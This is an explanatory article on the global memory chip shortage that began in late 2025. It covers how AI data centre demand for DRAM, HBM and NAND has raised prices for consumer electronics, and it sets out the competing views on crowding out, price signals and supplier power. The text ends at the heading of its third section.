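# AI demand for memory chips, the price of consumer electronics, and who pays for the data centre buildout

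## How memory chips are made, sold and priced

Computer memory is the hardware in a phone, laptop or server that holds data, either while a program needs it or permanently. It has been in short supply since late 2025. Companies that build data centres for artificial intelligence have bought so many memory chips that prices have reached record highs. Makers of phones, laptops and games consoles now pay more for memory, and many charge more for their products or put less memory in them. People disagree about what caused the shortage and who is paying for the AI buildout, and much of the disagreement depends on how the industry makes and sells its chips.

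### The chips and what they go into

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a device's fast working memory. Each cell stores one bit, a one or a zero, as electric charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. NAND flash traps charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, so phones and computers use it to store photos, apps and files.

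High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits right beside an AI processor and sends it data over a thousand or more parallel connections. AI processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their buyers value HBM's speed highly. HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM and comes in several types.

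| Memory | Main uses |
|---|---|
| HBM | AI processors |
| DDR4 and DDR5 | Laptops, desktop computers, servers |
| LPDDR (low-power) | Phones, thin laptops, some AI servers |
| GDDR (graphics) | Graphics cards, games consoles |
| NAND flash | Phone storage, memory cards, solid-state drives (SSDs) in computers and data centres |

An AI data centre buys products from nearly every row of the table. Its processors use HBM, and the servers around them use DDR5 or LPDDR and many SSDs. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, each central processor comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). That is as much working memory as 125 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

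Chipmakers make hundreds of chips at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and they measure a factory's capacity in wafers per month. A DRAM factory can make laptop memory, phone memory or the chips for an HBM stack, and a company that gives more wafers to one has fewer for the others. NAND needs its own production lines, but many of them belong to the same companies, which decide how to divide new investment between DRAM and NAND. A wafer takes roughly three months to process and a new factory takes years to build, so output responds slowly to price.

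### Who makes them

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the DRAM market. In the third quarter of 2026 Samsung took 37.8% of worldwide DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A few years ago the three made nearly all DRAM, but their combined share of revenue is now 87%. Counterpoint puts the Chinese maker CXMT at 9%, down from 10% a quarter earlier. A few small Taiwanese firms, of which Nanya is the largest, share most of the rest. They specialise in older types of chip, and their sales are growing faster than those of the big three, which are moving to newer types.

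The NAND market is less concentrated. Samsung had 28% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and SK hynix had 19%, according to Counterpoint data reported in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026). China's YMTC has become a serious competitor. It held 14% of the market by quantity shipped, behind only Samsung and SK hynix.

### Contract prices, spot prices and the chain to the shop

Memory is close to a commodity. A DDR5 chip from Micron meets the same standard as one from Samsung, so buyers can switch between suppliers, and prices swing with supply and demand much as they do for oil or grain.

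Most memory is sold under contract. A big customer, such as a phone maker or a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres, like Amazon or Microsoft), negotiates a price with the chipmaker for the coming month or quarter. *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026) describes a round of negotiations in July 2026 in which prices were rising faster than the industry had expected and older chips were also becoming more expensive. Since the shortage began, chipmakers have also signed more long-term agreements, which last several years and often include committed volumes, minimum prices or payment in advance. Some also set a maximum price. According to Evertiq, TrendForce estimates that these price ceilings now cover nearly half of the volume that buyers purchase, and considers them one reason price increases are slowing.

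The spot price is the price of chips for immediate sale. Distributors and traders deal in small lots, and quotes change from day to day. Buyers can refuse to pay more when sellers raise their prices. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update* reported that the mainstream DDR4 chip gained only 0.28% during one such stand-off. In mid-November 2026, sellers cut prices to clear stock while buyers waited for a further fall, the Korean journalist 서 (2026) reported in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. Traders watch the spot market for early signs of a turn, but it has little trading, and a drop there may take months to reach contract prices or never reach them.

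The two prices can differ widely. On 27 November 2026 a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, which would cost about $483. At the average price chipmakers received in the third quarter, which Counterpoint puts at $1.90 a gigabit, the same amount of memory would cost about $243. The comparison is rough, because the average covers every kind of DRAM and comes from an earlier quarter, but it gives an idea of the prices a small manufacturer without a contract faces. Also on 27 November, an 8-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 type cost $42.71, which is more per gigabit than DDR5. This is probably because the large makers are phasing out DDR4 faster than owners of older equipment can stop using it.

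Memory chips reach consumers by two main routes. Phone and laptop brands mostly buy chips from the chipmaker, build them into devices and sell these to retailers. The memory sticks and SSDs that people buy separately come from module makers, which buy chips or whole NAND wafers, assemble them and sell the products under their own brands. Module makers have weak claims on supply when chips are scarce. In September 2026, Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reported on the position of Team Group, a Taiwanese module maker, as chipmakers committed more and more of their output to long-term customers. By October, NAND wafers had also become so expensive that shops could no longer pass the cost on, and module makers had begun to buy more cautiously, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

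Every firm in the supply chain holds stock, which delays the effect of a price change. Lenovo, the largest PC maker, entered the winter of 2025 with about 50% more memory than it normally keeps. In the autumn of 2026, phone makers were still mostly using storage chips they had bought earlier. Shoppers may therefore see a price rise well after the chipmaker's customers do, and may wait as long for any price cut.

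### From the slump of 2022 to December 2026

The present shortage follows a glut. Households and companies bought many computers and phones during the COVID-19 pandemic, then cut back in 2022. Memory prices collapsed and the large makers lost money, so they cut production through 2023 to raise prices.

Demand recovered in 2024, when the boom in generative AI created a market for HBM that the industry could not fill, and the three makers devoted more and more of their wafers to it. For most of 2025 the shortage affected AI companies but not shoppers. Then, in the autumn, prices of conventional DRAM and NAND jumped as well. In October OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix covering memory for its Stargate data centres. Press reports put the amount at up to 40% of the world's DRAM output. The letters were not orders, but they gave other buyers reason to hurry. Contract prices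 for some NAND wafers rose by more than 60% in November alone. By early December shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, were limiting how much memory each customer could buy, and Micron had decided to close Crucial, its consumer brand.

Contract prices rose steeply in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that by the end of June the shortage had spread from HBM and premium DRAM to almost every category of memory. TrendForce then forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise a further 13–18% in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). Much of the buying came from hyperscalers. TrendForce forecast in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the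 year.

Little of the growth in DRAM revenue in the third quarter came from selling more chips. According to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, revenue reached nearly $200 billion, more than four and a half times the total a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. HBM, where the shortage began, was no longer the fastest-growing segment. ifeng reports from the same research that HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because conventional DRAM revenue rose several times over.

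In early December 2026, prices for the two main kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND, are moving in different directions. The contract price of the standard NAND chip for USB drives and memory cards fell by 8% in November to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months, according to Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). The fall does not necessarily mean that chips have become plentiful. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) explains that customers switched to other kinds of NAND because this one had become so expensive and hard to get. A broader sign of weakness is that Chinese cloud companies have cut their SSD orders for 2027 by more than North American customers have increased theirs, according to TrendForce research reported by 권.

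DRAM contract prices are still rising. Standard PC memory set another record in November after eight monthly rises in a row, although weak PC sales slowed the increase. By another count, published in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, DRAM is at a record for the tenth month in a row and costs more than twice what it did in late 2025. Some buyers, especially in China, have begun delaying purchases because of the cost, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026).

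Forecasters expect the gap between DRAM and NAND prices to widen. TrendForce forecasts that NAND contract prices will slip by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and that prices for all NAND products will be falling from the second quarter. It expects conventional DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the current quarter, 5–10% in early 2027 and no more than 5% a quarter by the second half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). On this forecast, DRAM would not get cheaper in 2027. Counterpoint does not expect the main new factories to start production until 2028. Samsung says the shortage will last through 2028, but it has a financial interest in customers believing this.

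The 2026 memory shortage has a different cause from the chip shortage of 2020–23. The earlier one began when the pandemic closed factories, disrupted shipping and abruptly shifted demand from cars to home computers. The scarcest parts were often cheap controller chips for vehicles and appliances, and the shortage eased as production and orders came back into balance. In 2026, memory factories are running and shipping slightly more than they did a year ago, but a new group of customers wants the output and can pay more for it than the old ones. Their demand won't necessarily fade as the pandemic's disruptions did.

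### Three accounts of the shortage

One view is that AI buyers are crowding out consumers. Hyperscalers can outbid a phone maker for almost any chip, and wafers used for HBM and server memory are not available for phones and laptops. Others see high prices as the normal cure for a shortage. They argue that memory has always swung between shortage and glut, and that high prices make buyers economise and fund the factories that end the shortage. A third camp blames the suppliers, because three companies with 87% of DRAM sales can choose whom to serve and have little reason to expand quickly. In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, written for the hardware review site GamersNexus, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) hold the manufacturers "at fault" and argue that large long-term agreements with a few customers have suppressed the cycle that used to bring prices down.

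These accounts can all be partly true, and supporters of each can point to the recent fall in NAND prices. Prices fell as Chinese AI companies cut their orders, expensive chips drove customers to substitutes, and YMTC added supply in a market with more competitors than DRAM has. The supporters disagree about how much of the price rise AI caused, how much of it reaches shoppers, who gets chips during the shortage, and who ends up paying and who gains. The answers matter most to their dispute over whether governments could direct memory to end users by regulation or would only prolong the shortage.

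## The case that AI buyers are crowding out consumers

On 3 June 2026, nine US trade associations wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries about "an urgent imbalance in the market for memory chips". The associations, which include the cable industry's NCTA, represent broadband providers, makers of cars and medical devices, and large retailers, all of which buy memory inside the equipment they use or sell. They wrote in NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) that AI data centres "consume an enormous share of available memory chip capacity", leaving other industries with fewer chips at much higher prices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*, this was the first time several industries had jointly pressed for federal intervention in the shortage.

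In December 2025 the market research firm IDC described "a potentially permanent, strategic reallocation of the world's silicon wafer capacity". IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) explains that phones and PCs were the main source of demand for DRAM and NAND for decades, but hyperscalers' demand has pushed the three big makers towards more profitable data centre products. IDC called this a "zero-sum game", in which each wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia processor is unavailable for mid-range phones.

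The investment bank Morgan Stanley gave the phenomenon its popular name, "chipflation", in June 2026. The bank defines it as a shift from falling prices in microelectronics to sustained increases, according to ANI's *AI Demand Drives Memory Shortage Through 2027* (2026). The price of a gigabyte of working memory fell by a factor of ten every five years from 1957 to 2020, or about 37% a year. Memory prices have since risen more than sixfold in a single year. Axios' *Why "chipflation" is here to stay* (2026) quotes the bank's conclusion that the old trend "no longer applies in the AI economy".

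Commentators have put the complaint more bluntly. Lee (2026) objects in *The AI Memory Crunch Is Coming for Your Wallet* that everyone must pay for the AI boom "regardless of any interest in using it". Rabii (2026) writes in *AI's memory chip shortage is quietly taxing the entire economy* that the rush for HBM is "squeezing out nearly every other buyer". Rabii runs a company that designs memory systems, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

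### How the squeeze works

AI servers need both HBM and DDR5, and their buyers order HBM far in advance. Micron had allocated all of its 2026 HBM output by the end of 2025, according to a June research note from S&P Global (2026).

HBM was also much more profitable than commodity DRAM when the shift began. The Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China Hawks for Higher Prices of Digital Devices* (2026) puts profit margins at 70% or more on HBM and 20–30% on commodity DRAM. A maker with a full factory could therefore raise its profits by moving wafers from commodity DRAM to HBM.

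The gap in margins between HBM and conventional DRAM has probably closed. According to S&P Global's note, Micron forecast a company-wide gross margin of 81% for the spring quarter of 2026, which it could not reach if its conventional DRAM still earned 20–30%. Memory makers now give up a great deal of profit when they move a wafer out of DDR5, so they will probably shift fewer additional wafers to HBM than they did in 2024 and 2025. AI demand can still squeeze device makers through ordinary server memory, because memory makers can sell the same DDR5 output to hyperscalers or laptop brands.

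Switching wafers from DDR5 to HBM takes more memory from DDR5 buyers, including device makers, than it gives to AI buyers, because HBM needs about three times the wafer area per bit. Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers a month, all of them DDR5, and each yields one unit of memory. If chipmakers switch ten of those wafers to HBM, DDR5 output falls by 10 units, but the ten wafers yield only about 3.3 units of HBM. Total output drops to about 93.3 units.

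HBM takes more than three times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5, and the ratio is rising, according to a Micron executive's remarks summarised by S&P Global. As the ratio rises, each HBM order uses more wafers. If one unit is the amount of memory on a DDR5 wafer, an HBM order for 10 units takes 30 wafers at three to one and 40 at four to one. At either ratio, device makers lose one unit of DDR5 for each wafer switched to HBM.

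Morgan Stanley forecasts that HBM will take about 34% of leading-edge memory wafers by 2028, up from 6% in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Chipflation Explained*. If the total number of those wafers stayed the same, the share left for other memory would fall from 94% to 66%, or 30% fewer wafers. The total would have to grow by 42% to keep the number left for other memory at its 2023 level.

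Makers are adding wafers, and each new generation of chip fits more bits on a wafer. IDC itself expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026 and NAND supply by 17%, which it considered low by historical standards. "Zero-sum" therefore describes a full factory well over one month but poorly over several years. Over the longer period, crowding out means that less memory goes to devices than otherwise would, though the amount may still grow.

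Morgan Stanley projects that even if DRAM wafer capacity grows 30% by 2027, supply for phones, PCs, cars and industrial equipment will fall 12–15% short of demand, ANI reports. Outlook Business reports a forecast gap of 15% for PCs and 12% for phones, equal to the memory in about 58 million PCs and 134 million phones. These forecasts depend on the level of demand assumed. At high enough prices the gap closes, because people buy fewer devices or accept less memory in them.

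The argument is weaker for storage. IDC counts laptop SSDs among the products hurt by HBM, but SSDs use NAND, which is made on separate production lines, so HBM can take investment away from NAND but can't take its wafers. Data centres put more direct pressure on the SSD market by buying SSDs themselves.

Device makers compete for the memory chips that AI buyers leave, and some redesign their products to need fewer. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026), by an engineer at the hardware maker Gigabyte, analyses one such design. A standard DDR5 module built from today's common chips needs eight of them and holds at least 16 gigabytes. Leaving half the module empty allows an 8-gigabyte version with four chips. Ke estimates that office software would run 2–8% slower on this version, while tasks that need a lot of data from memory, such as running an AI model on the computer's main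 processor, would run 40–60% slower. The shortage may therefore leave shoppers with a slower computer even if the price does not rise.

### Why hyperscalers outbid device makers

The most a company can pay for memory without losing money is what it expects to earn from the finished product, minus its other costs. In an invented example, a cheap phone brings its maker $150, and everything in it except the memory costs $115. The maker can pay at most $35 for the memory, which is 40% more than the $25 it used to cost. In the same example, the owner of an AI server expects it to earn $700,000 over its life and has other costs of $400,000. The owner can pay up to $300,000 for memory that used to cost $50,000, or six times the old price. An owner who has already bought the processors and put up the building can justify paying even more, because neither earns anything without memory.

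Phone makers have little room to absorb such increases. IDC estimated that, before most of the price rise, memory made up 15–20% of the total cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10–15% in a high-end one. Makers of cheap phones have thin margins, and their customers are the least able to pay more.

Hyperscalers have absorbed far larger sums. In April 2026 Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending for the year to higher chip prices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI 'chipflation' spreading from data centres to wider economy, Morgan Stanley warns*. The same purchases would otherwise have cost about $165 billion, so higher chip prices added about 15%. Morgan Stanley's Shawn Kim calls hyperscalers' demand highly inelastic, meaning they cut purchases very little when prices rise. Kim therefore argues in The Corner's *Market underestimating 'chipflation' despite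 memory prices rising sixfold over past year* that the problem is allocation as well as capacity.

Memory has become a large expense for these companies, and TrendForce forecasts that it will take nearly half of the largest ones' capital spending this year. They keep buying because they expect AI servers to earn much more than they cost, but they could be wrong. The research firm TS Lombard, cited by Outlook Business, argues that much of today's AI revenue circulates among cloud providers, chipmakers and AI developers, and that the boom will last only if businesses and consumers use AI more widely. Some buyers also respond to price, as the delayed DRAM purchases in China show.

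Analysts disagree about how long the squeeze will last. IDC called the shift of wafers to AI "potentially permanent", but the same article predicts the end of cheap memory only "at least in the medium term". In February 2026 it forecast that phone shipments would fall 12.9% that year, more than twice the drop in its pessimistic scenario of two months earlier, and it did not expect memory prices to return to 2025 levels within its forecast period (IDC, 2026). Morgan Stanley says the surge "could be" a durable reset. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) that this one looks like the others, only bigger. So far DRAM prices fit the view of IDC and Morgan Stanley better than NAND prices do. Even if the shift in wafers lasts, prices may not stay high, because new factories could eventually supply both AI buyers and consumers.

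### What the trade associations want

The nine associations made seven requests of the US government, most of them about supply. The associations want faster construction of memory factories in the United States and allied countries, fewer regulatory barriers to new capacity, and use of recent trade and investment deals to strengthen supply chains. They also suggest using programmes under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. They ask for quicker approval when makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, switch to a different chip, and they want the government to monitor the memory market closely.

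The associations make only one request that is directly about who gets the chips, which is that the government ensure memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market". They do not say how much would be adequate or which buyers should receive less. They also do not name a law that would let officials decide, which matters because two of the three big suppliers are South Korean. Their own members might disagree about the allocation, since a carmaker and a broadband company could want the same chips. SEMI (2026), the trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, responds that memory producers already set aside some output for critical sectors.

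In August 2026 a policy report made much the same diagnosis but recommended something quite different. Fox Business' *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply* identifies the publisher as the Abundance Institute, a US think tank that promotes emerging technologies. The institute warns of higher prices and shortages that "may persist for years" as makers shift capacity to HBM. It wants Washington to avoid new tariffs and other trade restrictions, but does not ask officials to redirect the chips. It also wants the Federal Trade Commission to study how the big makers divide their capacity between HBM and conventional DRAM. The institute suggests this could confirm that each firm "is independently responding to price signals".

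The Internet Governance Project also accepts that AI demand set off the shortage, but considers this "only half of the story". It blames US trade controls on China for keeping out production that could have eased the shortage. The two explanations are compatible, because a surge in demand raises prices this much only if supply cannot keep up, and trade barriers may be one reason it has not.

### Whether the chips are going to the wrong buyers

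The mechanism is well supported, at least for DRAM. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres of all kinds will take 50–70% of the memory chips made this year. The weakest point in the case is the claim that the chips are going to the wrong buyers, which does not follow from AI companies paying more than phone makers. Some people go without whenever a good is scarce, and the usual argument for letting price decide who gets it is that the highest bidder expects to get the most value from it.

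Economists distinguish this kind of harm, which they call a pecuniary externality, from pollution. A factory that dirties a river harms people downstream without giving anyone a matching benefit. When a hyperscaler bids up the price of memory, phone buyers pay more, but memory makers receive the extra money. The effect on other people works only through prices, and economists do not usually count it as waste in a competitive market. Rabii's comparison with a tax overlooks who receives the money. Tax revenue goes to a government that can spend it on the public, while the proceeds of the shortage go to chipmakers and their shareholders.

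Critics of the AI buyers need a further argument to show that the allocation is wrong. They could argue that companies are ordering more than they need. Axios reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts have begun to speak of a "Fear of Missing Procurement", and if buyers stockpile chips out of fear, some memory will sit in warehouses while device makers go without. Critics could also argue that investors have overestimated what AI will earn, in which case hyperscalers are outbidding everyone else by mistake. But an official who wanted to overrule the hyperscalers would have to forecast AI profits better than they do.

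The argument from fairness is that what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as on how much they want something, so a family that needs its first smartphone cannot outbid Microsoft. The Internet Governance Project quotes figures showing that sales of phones under $100 in India fell 59% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In Africa, phones under $200 made up 81% of shipments in 2025. For many of these buyers a cheap phone is the only way to get online, so losing it may harm them more than a smaller data centre would harm anyone else. That is a reason to help them, but the help could be cheaper phones or money towards one, rather than rules on how chipmakers use their wafers.

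## The case that high prices are the cure

On 1 July 2026, four weeks after the nine trade associations asked Washington to act, the chip industry group SEMI sent four cabinet secretaries its own advice, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). SEMI represents more than 3,000 companies that make chips or supply the equipment and materials for making them. It agrees with the associations that AI demand caused the shortage, and expects the shift of wafers to HBM to further reduce the supply of memory for laptops and phones. But it argues that companies are already responding by building factories and signing long-term agreements, and that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions risk prolonging the demand downturn", by which it presumably means the shortage.

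SEMI does ask the government for longer-lasting tax credits for chip factories and faster permits. It also suggests tax credits for people who buy electronics, though these would give buyers less reason to economise.

### How a high price can end a shortage

SEMI's letter doesn't explain the economics behind its warning, but the reasoning is standard. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to show how price signals work. When tin costs more, users who can manage with less of it do so, which leaves more for those who cannot. None of them needs to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

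Some memory buyers have reacted as Hayek would have predicted. Since the first half of 2026, cloud providers and server makers have moved some servers from 96 and 128 gigabyte memory modules to 32 and 64 gigabyte ones, according to TrendForce research cited in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). So even hyperscalers seem to be economising a little, although the smaller modules may have been the only ones they could get.

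High prices also pay for new factories. A memory factory costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, and has to earn most of that back in the few years when memory is scarce. Suppose a $20 billion factory runs for ten years. In a good year it earns $6 billion more than it costs to run, and in an ordinary year $1 billion. With three good years and seven ordinary ones, it earns $25 billion, so it is worth building. If a government caps prices and the good years bring in only $3 billion each, the total falls to $16 billion and the company does not build. A cap would also encourage buyers to order more memory while supply stayed the same, so more of them would get less than they ordered.

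### What the industry is building

SEMI (2026) forecasts that memory makers will spend $52 billion in 2026 on equipment for factories that use 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size. That is 29% more than in 2025, and SEMI expects spending to rise to $57 billion in 2027. About $37 billion of the 2026 total is for DRAM and $14 billion for NAND. In its letter, SEMI also projects that memory output, measured in bits, will grow by 19% a year.

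Most of that growth would have to come from better use of existing factories. SEMI expects wafer capacity to rise only about 2%, from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. To raise output by 19% in 2027, makers would need roughly 16% more bits from the average wafer. They can get more bits by moving to newer processes that make smaller memory cells, and much of the equipment spending is for that. But Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) warned investors that each new process now brings a smaller gain than the last, while HBM lowers the number of bits per wafer. Micron still expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20% in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, shipments in the third quarter were only about 4% higher than a year earlier.

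Large increases in wafer capacity need new buildings. When SK hynix broke ground at Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2025, it said it would complete the first building in May 2027. Samsung stopped work on P5, its fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, after the last slump, but said in November 2025 that it would restart construction and begin production in 2028. Micron gave most of its dates in the March remarks, and EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* reports its plan for Hiroshima.

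| Factory | Company's target |
|---|---|
| SK hynix, Yongin | First building complete in May 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan (an existing factory it bought) | Significant shipments in the financial year that starts in September 2027 |
| Samsung, P5 | Start of production in 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | Equipment moves in during the second half of 2028 |
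| Micron, Singapore (NAND) | First wafers in the second half of 2028 |

More memory capacity should follow. Samsung and SK hynix plan to double theirs over five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026). That is about 15% a year, far more than the 2% SEMI expects for the whole industry in 2027.

A factory takes years because most of the work has to happen in sequence. The builder first puts up a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The chipmaker then installs the machines and runs trial wafers until most of the chips on each one work. In June 2026 Micron told investors that long construction times, permits, power supply and a shortage of skilled workers were slowing the industry down. Even after the first wafers appear, output takes a few more quarters to become significant, so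 Micron's Idaho factory will probably add little to supply before 2028. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that building a memory factory and bringing it up to scale often takes three to five years.

### The memory cycle

The delay between deciding to build a factory and selling its first chips helps explain why memory swings between shortage and glut. When prices are high, every maker has a reason to expand, and none can be sure how much its rivals will add. The new factories open at about the same time, often after demand has weakened. A finished factory costs almost as much to leave idle as to run, so makers keep producing and prices collapse. They then lose money and cut investment, which leaves them short of capacity when demand recovers.

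The cycle of 2017–19 followed most of this pattern. Cloud companies were buying servers quickly and phones were gaining memory. Worldwide memory sales doubled from $77 billion in 2016 to $158 billion in 2018, according to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, and makers expanded. In late 2018 the cloud companies, which had built up inventories, slowed their purchases. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell 64%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.94 the following July. Memory sales fell by a third in 2019, to $106 billion. SK hynix's operating profit fell by 87%, and the company cut production and investment.

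The next glut was worse. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. Samsung stopped work during this slump on P5, a factory that might otherwise be making chips by now.

People who see high prices as the cure expect this shortage to end as earlier ones did. Deloitte notes that past surges in memory prices lasted 12 to 18 months. The current surge began in autumn 2025, so it is not yet unusually long, but Deloitte expects it to outlast the others because advanced capacity now takes longer to build and costs more.

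Some investors are already worried about the next glut. In March 2026 Micron said its capital spending would exceed $25 billion in its financial year, above the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and the news overshadowed an otherwise strong forecast, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory shares had stalled by July as investors wondered whether AI spending would end in oversupply. A glut would help buyers of phones and laptops, but fear of one makes chipmakers slower to build.

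### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the shortage will ease range from 2027 to 2030 or later. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and thinks the market could shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). TrendForce expects memory prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Counterpoint's research director also names 2028 as the likely turning point (Hwang, 2026, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*).

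Other forecasters expect a longer wait. *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, predicted in February that NAND supply would stay tight through 2027 and DRAM supply through 2030. The NAND forecast already looks too gloomy, given November's price cut and TrendForce's forecast of further falls. Deloitte thinks the shortage may last until 2029 or 2030 if hyperscalers keep buying.

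The memory makers' forecasts for the end of the shortage are mostly among the later ones. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). In June Micron expected supply to improve gradually in 2028, but by the end of September it forecast that both 2027 and 2028 would be "much tighter" than 2026. CSIS reports that SK hynix's chief executive has warned that demand could still exceed supply in 2030. The makers know their order books and building plans best, but they also gain if customers expect years of scarcity, because such customers are more willing to sign long contracts now. The chief executive of Dell, which buys memory rather than sells it, has also warned that the shortage could last until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028*.

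### How well the price signal is working

SEMI's advice serves the interests of its members, who include Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Price controls would reduce those companies' profits. SEMI's members also include equipment makers, which gain from every new factory, even one that later loses money. The Next Web's *The chip industry has a warning for Trump* (2026) sums up the industry's message as "You cannot regulate more chips into existence." That is true of the next year or two, but higher prices cannot create many more chips in that time either.

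Micron's factory in Idaho shows how little higher prices can speed up construction. In September 2025, before most of the price rise, Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027. By December it had brought the date forward to mid-2027, as MarketBeat (2025) reported. Micron's DRAM prices rose by around 65% in the following quarter, but the date did not change. Higher prices did persuade Micron to spend more, including on the factory in Taiwan and the new one in Singapore, but those factories will mainly add supply from 2028.

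Whether price controls would delay investment therefore depends on how long companies expect them to last. A cap that expired at the end of 2027 would not affect the sales of a factory that opens in 2028. Companies might still build less if they feared, reasonably, that the government would extend the cap or impose another in the next shortage. They might also need today's profits to pay for construction. This is less convincing for Micron, which had $6.9 billion left in the quarter to February 2026 after spending $5 billion on buildings and equipment. SEMI's argument is strong against permanent controls but weaker against a brief cap, though a brief cap would not produce any extra chips.

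There are also signs that makers are not allocating memory by price alone. If they were, the price would rise until buyers wanted only what was available. But the president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said in November that customers were receiving about half the DRAM they asked for, EconoTimes reports, though some probably ask for more than they need because they expect to get less. Makers charge contract customers less than the spot price and choose how much each one gets. A small manufacturer that pays about twice the contract price on the spot market may value a chip more than a contract customer does, so some chips are not going to the buyers who would pay most.

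Where price does decide, poor households are at a disadvantage, and so are universities, small companies and even governments, which CSIS says find higher memory prices harder to absorb than hyperscalers do. AI companies may also be bidding on forecasts that prove too high. The letters of intent that OpenAI signed in 2025 covered up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to CSIS, and OpenAI will need that many only if demand for its services keeps growing very fast. If demand falls short, high prices will have paid for factories that aren't needed. Memory would then become cheap, but people who had to replace a phone or laptop in the meantime would already have paid more.

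The long-term agreements that SEMI recommends weaken the price signal in some ways. By June Micron had signed 16, which generally last three years for automotive customers and five for others. Customers must pay for a fixed quantity whether or not they take it, and the largest contracts set a minimum price and a maximum close to the market price of spring 2026. The guaranteed income makes it safer to build a factory, but a customer that has to pay for its chips anyway has little reason to use fewer, unless it can resell the surplus. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multiyear agreements. As these contracts cover more of the memory supply, a smaller share is left for everyone else, and the price of that share has to move more when supply or demand changes.

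For high prices to end a shortage, suppliers must also expand production. IDC (2026) blames the current shortage mainly on AI demand, but also on "deliberate supply discipline among major producers". It says those producers are putting newer processes and profits ahead of volume.

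## The case that three dominant suppliers are the problem

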